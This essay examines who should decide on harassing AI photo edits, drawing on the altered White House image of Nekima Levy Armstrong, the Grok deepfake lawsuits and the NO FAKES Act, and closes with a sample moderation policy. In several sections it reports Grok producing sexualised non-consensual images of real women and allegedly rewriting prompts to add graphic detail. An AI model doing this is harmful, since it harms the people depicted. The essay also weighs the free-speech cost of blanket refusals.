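The decision about a possibly harassing edit could fall to the model, the app around it, the platform where the picture appears, or a court. Those who decide later usually have more information, so the model doesn't have to recognise every harassing request if one of them can deal with the picture. But by then more people may have seen it.

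| Who decides | Information available | When they can act | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The photo, the instruction and the conversation so far | Before the picture exists | A user loses one edit, or the target faces one more picture |
| The app around it | Account history, earlier refusals, and how many accounts have uploaded the same photo | Before the user gets the picture, or soon afterwards | A user loses the tool, or a repeat harasser keeps it |
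| The platform | The caption, the poster, the replies and any reports | After somebody posts the picture | The public loses a legitimate post, or the harassment keeps spreading |
| A court | Evidence and argument from both sides | Often months or years later | Somebody innocent pays damages or goes to prison, or the target gets nothing |

A single wrong refusal by a model does much less damage than a wrong conviction, so a model can reasonably refuse an edit on weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. But a model may repeat its mistake millions of times, and a refused user rarely gets the reasons or the appeal that a court would offer.

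### The picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP. On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested her over a protest during a service at a church in St Paul, where a local immigration official apparently serves as a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of the arrest that shows Armstrong with a neutral expression. According to CBS News, the White House posted its own version about half an hour later, which showed tears running down her face and had a caption calling her "a far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

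When reporters asked whether someone had altered the photo, the White House press office sent them a post in which Kaelan Dorr, a spokesman, called the picture a meme. "Enforcement of the law will continue," he wrote. "The memes will continue."

In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said the word "meme" seemed meant to present the picture as a joke and so protect the White House from criticism. Even Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend much of their time online would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might not. If he is right, the joke defence fails for viewers who don't recognise the picture as a meme.

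It is not clear which tool made the picture. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS News that the edit was probably made with AI. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* describes its reporters' checks of the photo with SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks that its AI tools leave in pictures. The first check indicated that somebody had used Google's AI to alter the photo. Later checks gave inconsistent results, and one classified the picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy.

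The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wrote in *Beware* (2026) that the edit also darkened Armstrong's skin. EFF quoted a New York Times report that the newspaper had made nearly identical images by giving Noem's photo to Gemini and Grok. So at least two major image editors would make this kind of edit, although this doesn't establish that the White House used either.

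Suppose someone at the White House did give Noem's photo to an AI image editor and ask for tears. A content-based rule would have allowed the edit, since crying is ordinary in pictures. A consent rule would have blocked it, and an exception for people in public office wouldn't have applied to Armstrong. A context-based rule might have blocked it too, because the photo shows a woman under arrest and a system with web search could probably have found the news story. But a refusal would have been only a small obstacle, since White House staff could have added the tears with ordinary photo software or run a freely available model on their own computers. It might still have stopped a less determined user, and it would have kept the company from helping.

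The app around the model could have marked the picture as altered. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the posted version had no visible watermark and that the change was apparent only when compared with the original. A hidden mark doesn't help much if the official checker gives different answers on different days. Noem's post was much better evidence, and EFF pointed out that the public might never have learned what happened without it.

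X was in the best position to act quickly, because official accounts had posted both versions there within half an hour of each other and many users were replying that the second looked manipulated. X could have attached the original photo to the altered one, reduced the altered one's spread or taken it down. Removing a government's post has an unusual drawback, because people have an interest in seeing what their government publishes, including its fakes. Attaching the original would have corrected the altered photo while leaving it available to the public.

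Meta acts on some altered pictures only if the person shown reports them. If X had followed that rule, it would have had to wait for a report from a woman in custody. Her lawyer could have reported the picture for her, but only if X accepted reports from representatives.

The criminal court would eventually have the fullest information, but it might have little power over the picture. Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said the White House was prejudicing potential jurors. Another defence lawyer, Jeffrey Lichtman, told The Intercept he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. A third, Ron Kuby, told The Intercept he would work to prevent a repeat, but didn't expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty.

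### What the law covers

Recent laws on AI pictures of real people deal mostly with intimate images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, bans publishing such images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, so its rule applies to the tool as well as the post. The UK has legislated against intimate deepfakes and "nudification" tools, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), though some of those measures still needed further steps in late October.

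A picture of a clothed woman crying falls outside all of these. NOTUS reported in January that the US had no federal law on non-consensual altered images in general. The target of an edit like this has to use older laws, which were not written with image editors in mind.

Defamation law covers false claims that damage a reputation. If someone posts a picture edited to make a woman look heavier and labels it as AI, it is hard to identify a false claim. The Armstrong picture did give a false impression, and whoever altered it presumably knew that, but Armstrong would have to show that appearing to cry had damaged her reputation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many wrongs, also excludes libel and slander.

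Harassment law has a different gap. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a "course of conduct", which for a single victim means conduct on at least two occasions. A man who sends his former partner 50 edited photos could easily meet that test, but a thousand strangers who each send the same person one photo generally would not, unless they had encouraged or helped one another.

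The British MP Jess Asato is relying on privacy and data protection law in her High Court claim over Grok's pictures of her. Many were not nude. Some showed her with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen. "It's the lack of consent," she told WIRED. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so her claim could in principle cover edits that the laws on intimate images do not.

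SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, denies liability. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company removed the pictures that broke its terms and defended leaving others up. It argued that reasonable people would recognise them as AI-generated and "fictitious and implausible", so they could not breach her privacy. This defence wouldn't help whoever posted the realistic picture of Armstrong, but it might well protect someone who posts an absurd picture of a classmate, even though the picture can humiliate the classmate without anyone believing it.

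Asato says X repeatedly rejected reports from her and others, and took the material down only after a lawyer contacted it. If so, the prospect of a lawsuit changed the platform's decision before any court ruled. But most targets can't easily hire a lawyer, and those who do may wait a long time. In January, women brought a proposed class action over Grok's pictures, and they were still arguing about where it should be heard in September, when a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

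### Suing the company or suing the user

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI on 23 November 2026. The states argue that the companies are responsible for Grok's sexualised pictures because they chose weak safeguards and misled the public about them. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's complaint, which alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" meant to attract users. The City of Baltimore (2026) had alleged in March that the companies marketed Grok as a general consumer product "without meaningful guardrails".

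Virginia and Oregon are both suing under consumer protection law. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Virginia's claims concern what the companies said or concealed about their safeguards, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon makes similar claims but also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Its law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation.

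If only misleading promises are unlawful, any company with an image editor can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing the tool. Oregon's additional claim would still apply to a company that admitted how little it checked. But both suits are about sexualised images, so even a complete victory might not change how Grok handles edits involving a headscarf or tears.

X's safety team replied that its rules prohibit explicit images of real people made without their consent, and that users had deliberately got round the safeguards. xAI had made a similar argument in July, when it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who was facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced.

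xAI's terms of service say that users must cover certain costs they cause the company. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI wants the court to make Harwood pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against it. The company's complaint also lists what it has done about other users in 2026, including suspending 52,222 accounts and sending 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. Those figures suggest that punishing users can work on a large scale. But a suspension usually comes after somebody has made the picture, and very few individuals could pay for a large company's lawsuits.

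xAI has also used its terms against a target. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York over sexualised Grok images of her. xAI countersued the same day, Newsday reported, because its user agreement requires such lawsuits to take place in Texas. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms don't apply, since she is suing over pictures that others made of her and not over her own use of the platform. The two sides were still arguing about it in August.

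Terms of service are a weak basis for protecting targets, because many targets never agreed to any. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, for example, says she never did.

A court could decide that a user is responsible for the image he asked for and that the company is responsible for making it easy to produce. How much the company contributed would then matter a good deal. In the Asato case, SpaceXSI says it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts. Asato says the company admits that it rewrote requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If that is right, the user is not the only author of the picture. The user's share of the responsibility is much larger when a private app only adds tears to a photo at his request.

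### The free-speech objection

Lawmakers could close the gap for clothed pictures by letting people sue over any realistic AI edit of them that they hadn't agreed to. The NO FAKES Act, a US bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2026, comes fairly close. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, it would give every person a property right against unauthorised "digital replicas" of their voice and appearance. These are realistic computer-generated recreations of someone in material they did not appear in, or in which their real performance was materially altered. ArcaMax reported that platforms could face penalties of up to $750,000 per unauthorised work.

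EFF opposes the NO FAKES Act. Writing for EFF in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) argues that a law aimed at harmful impersonation would make lawful speech easier to suppress. In *Tell Congress*, EFF objects that a broad right in someone's look and voice would also cover parody, news and criticism.

The objection is strongest when one considers how little the company earns from each edit. If it earns one cent per edit, and one edit in 75 million leads to a $750,000 penalty, the penalties would cancel out its earnings. Penalties would probably be much lower in practice, but even at $7,500, the company would only break even if one edit in 750,000 led to a penalty. No known system can judge harassment that accurately from a photo and a sentence. The cartoonist cares a great deal about her cartoon, but the company loses only a cent by refusing it, so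 its safest course is to refuse all edits of real people.

Such refusals would also mainly affect people who have no other way to edit images. A government has designers and its own computers, but someone who wants to answer the Armstrong picture with one mocking the president may have only a phone and a free app. A rule meant to protect people like Armstrong could easily end up protecting the people who posted her picture, since officials could also threaten to sue over pictures that mock them, and a company has little reason to defend a stranger's joke.

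Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and news and sports broadcasts from removal. The Washington Times (2026) quoted her but also reported that three Republican senators who supported moving the bill forward wanted more protection for free speech. One of them, Ted Cruz, called legislating in this area "complicated and fraught with peril".

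An exclusion for satire should help a defendant in court. It helps a user of an image editor less, because the company must guess in advance whether a judge would accept the picture as satire, and it is liable if it guesses wrong. The White House called its picture of Armstrong a meme, so it would presumably claim the exclusion too.

Another reply is that companies already have strong legal reasons to avoid sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented, yet they still let people edit portraits. This reasonably answers the most alarming predictions. But companies can avoid that liability without refusing other edits, because a classifier can recognise most sexual images. They have no similar way to tell which picture of a woman eating a burger is unlawful.

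Free speech also includes the target's speech, which pile-ons often suppress. That is a reason to act against harassment, but it doesn't show that penalizing each picture is the right response.

Lawmakers could choose a narrower kind of liability. They could require reasonable safeguards, somewhat as Oregon argues its law already does, and judge the whole system instead of each picture. Or they could penalise a company only when it ignores a valid report, so that it doesn't have to predict which edits will be cruel. The second approach would encourage companies to remove anything someone reports, and Meta has wrongly removed political satire even without that pressure. Both approaches still seem better suited to harmless-looking edits than a fine for each mistake.

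The objection is weaker when a company adopts stricter rules voluntarily. If one image editor refuses a request, the user can try another, which isn't possible under a law that covers them all. But if the few largest companies adopted the same rules, most people would notice little difference from such a law.

### Four edits under one mixed policy

A company could combine several of these approaches without waiting for new laws. Suppose one that runs both an image editor and a social network adopts this policy:

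1. It refuses sexualised pictures of real people, slurs written on their bodies, and changes to the bodies of people who look under 18.
2. When the picture would appear directly in a public thread, it also refuses to change a stranger's body, religious dress, expression or actions. The exceptions are people who have agreed and people who hold national office.
3. If 100 accounts edit the same photo in a day, it pauses changes to the person shown until a member of staff has looked at what is happening.
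4. The person shown, or somebody she has chosen, can report a picture. A member of staff reviews the report, and if it is valid, the company removes the picture and blocks further edits of the original photo.

Only the first rule is based purely on content. The second makes consent the default where harassment is easiest to commit and the company has the most context. The table applies the policy to the four recurring edits, assuming the target is an adult who holds no office.

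| Edit | In a private app | In a public reply to a stranger | Harassment that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone heavier | Allowed | Refused | A pupil makes the picture privately and posts it in the class chat |
| Removing a headscarf | Allowed | Refused | Somebody edits a photo of a woman in the street, who never finds out and so can't report it |
| Adding tears | Allowed | Refused | A government makes the picture elsewhere, and the platform decides to leave it up |
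| Adding junk food | Allowed | Refused | A crowd uses many different photos, or several companies' editors |

The policy would have stopped Grok from making many of the pictures it posted under women's photos in January, including some that showed no more skin than the originals. The patient could still see what the medicine might do, the make-up artist could still plan her padding, and a cartoonist could publish a picture of the prime minister dressed as a baby.

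Most of the remaining harassment gets through because the second rule depends on where someone makes the picture, and people can make it in one place and post it in another. Extending that rule to the company's private app would stop the pupil unless he lied about whose photo it was, but it would also block the make-up artist who has only a publicity photo.

The limit on one photo would still miss the first hundred pictures and interrupt the footballer's fans. Only the policy's provision for removal on report could have helped Armstrong after the White House posted its picture, and staff might reasonably have chosen to attach the original instead of removing the post. They would also have been judging a post by the government that regulates their company.

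The policy would also wrongly refuse some people. A woman who jokes with an old friend in a public thread would need his agreement before adding a burger to his photo. A cartoonist couldn't use the public editor to mock a billionaire who influences elections but holds no office. An exception for all public figures would help the cartoonist, but it might also leave unprotected a woman whom a pile-on has just made famous.

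Nothing would stop the man who edits a photo of his former partner to show her in front of the house with the green door. He uses the private app, changes only the background, edits the photo once and sends it to her alone. She can report the picture, but by then she knows he has found her address, and a single message may not be enough for a harassment case.
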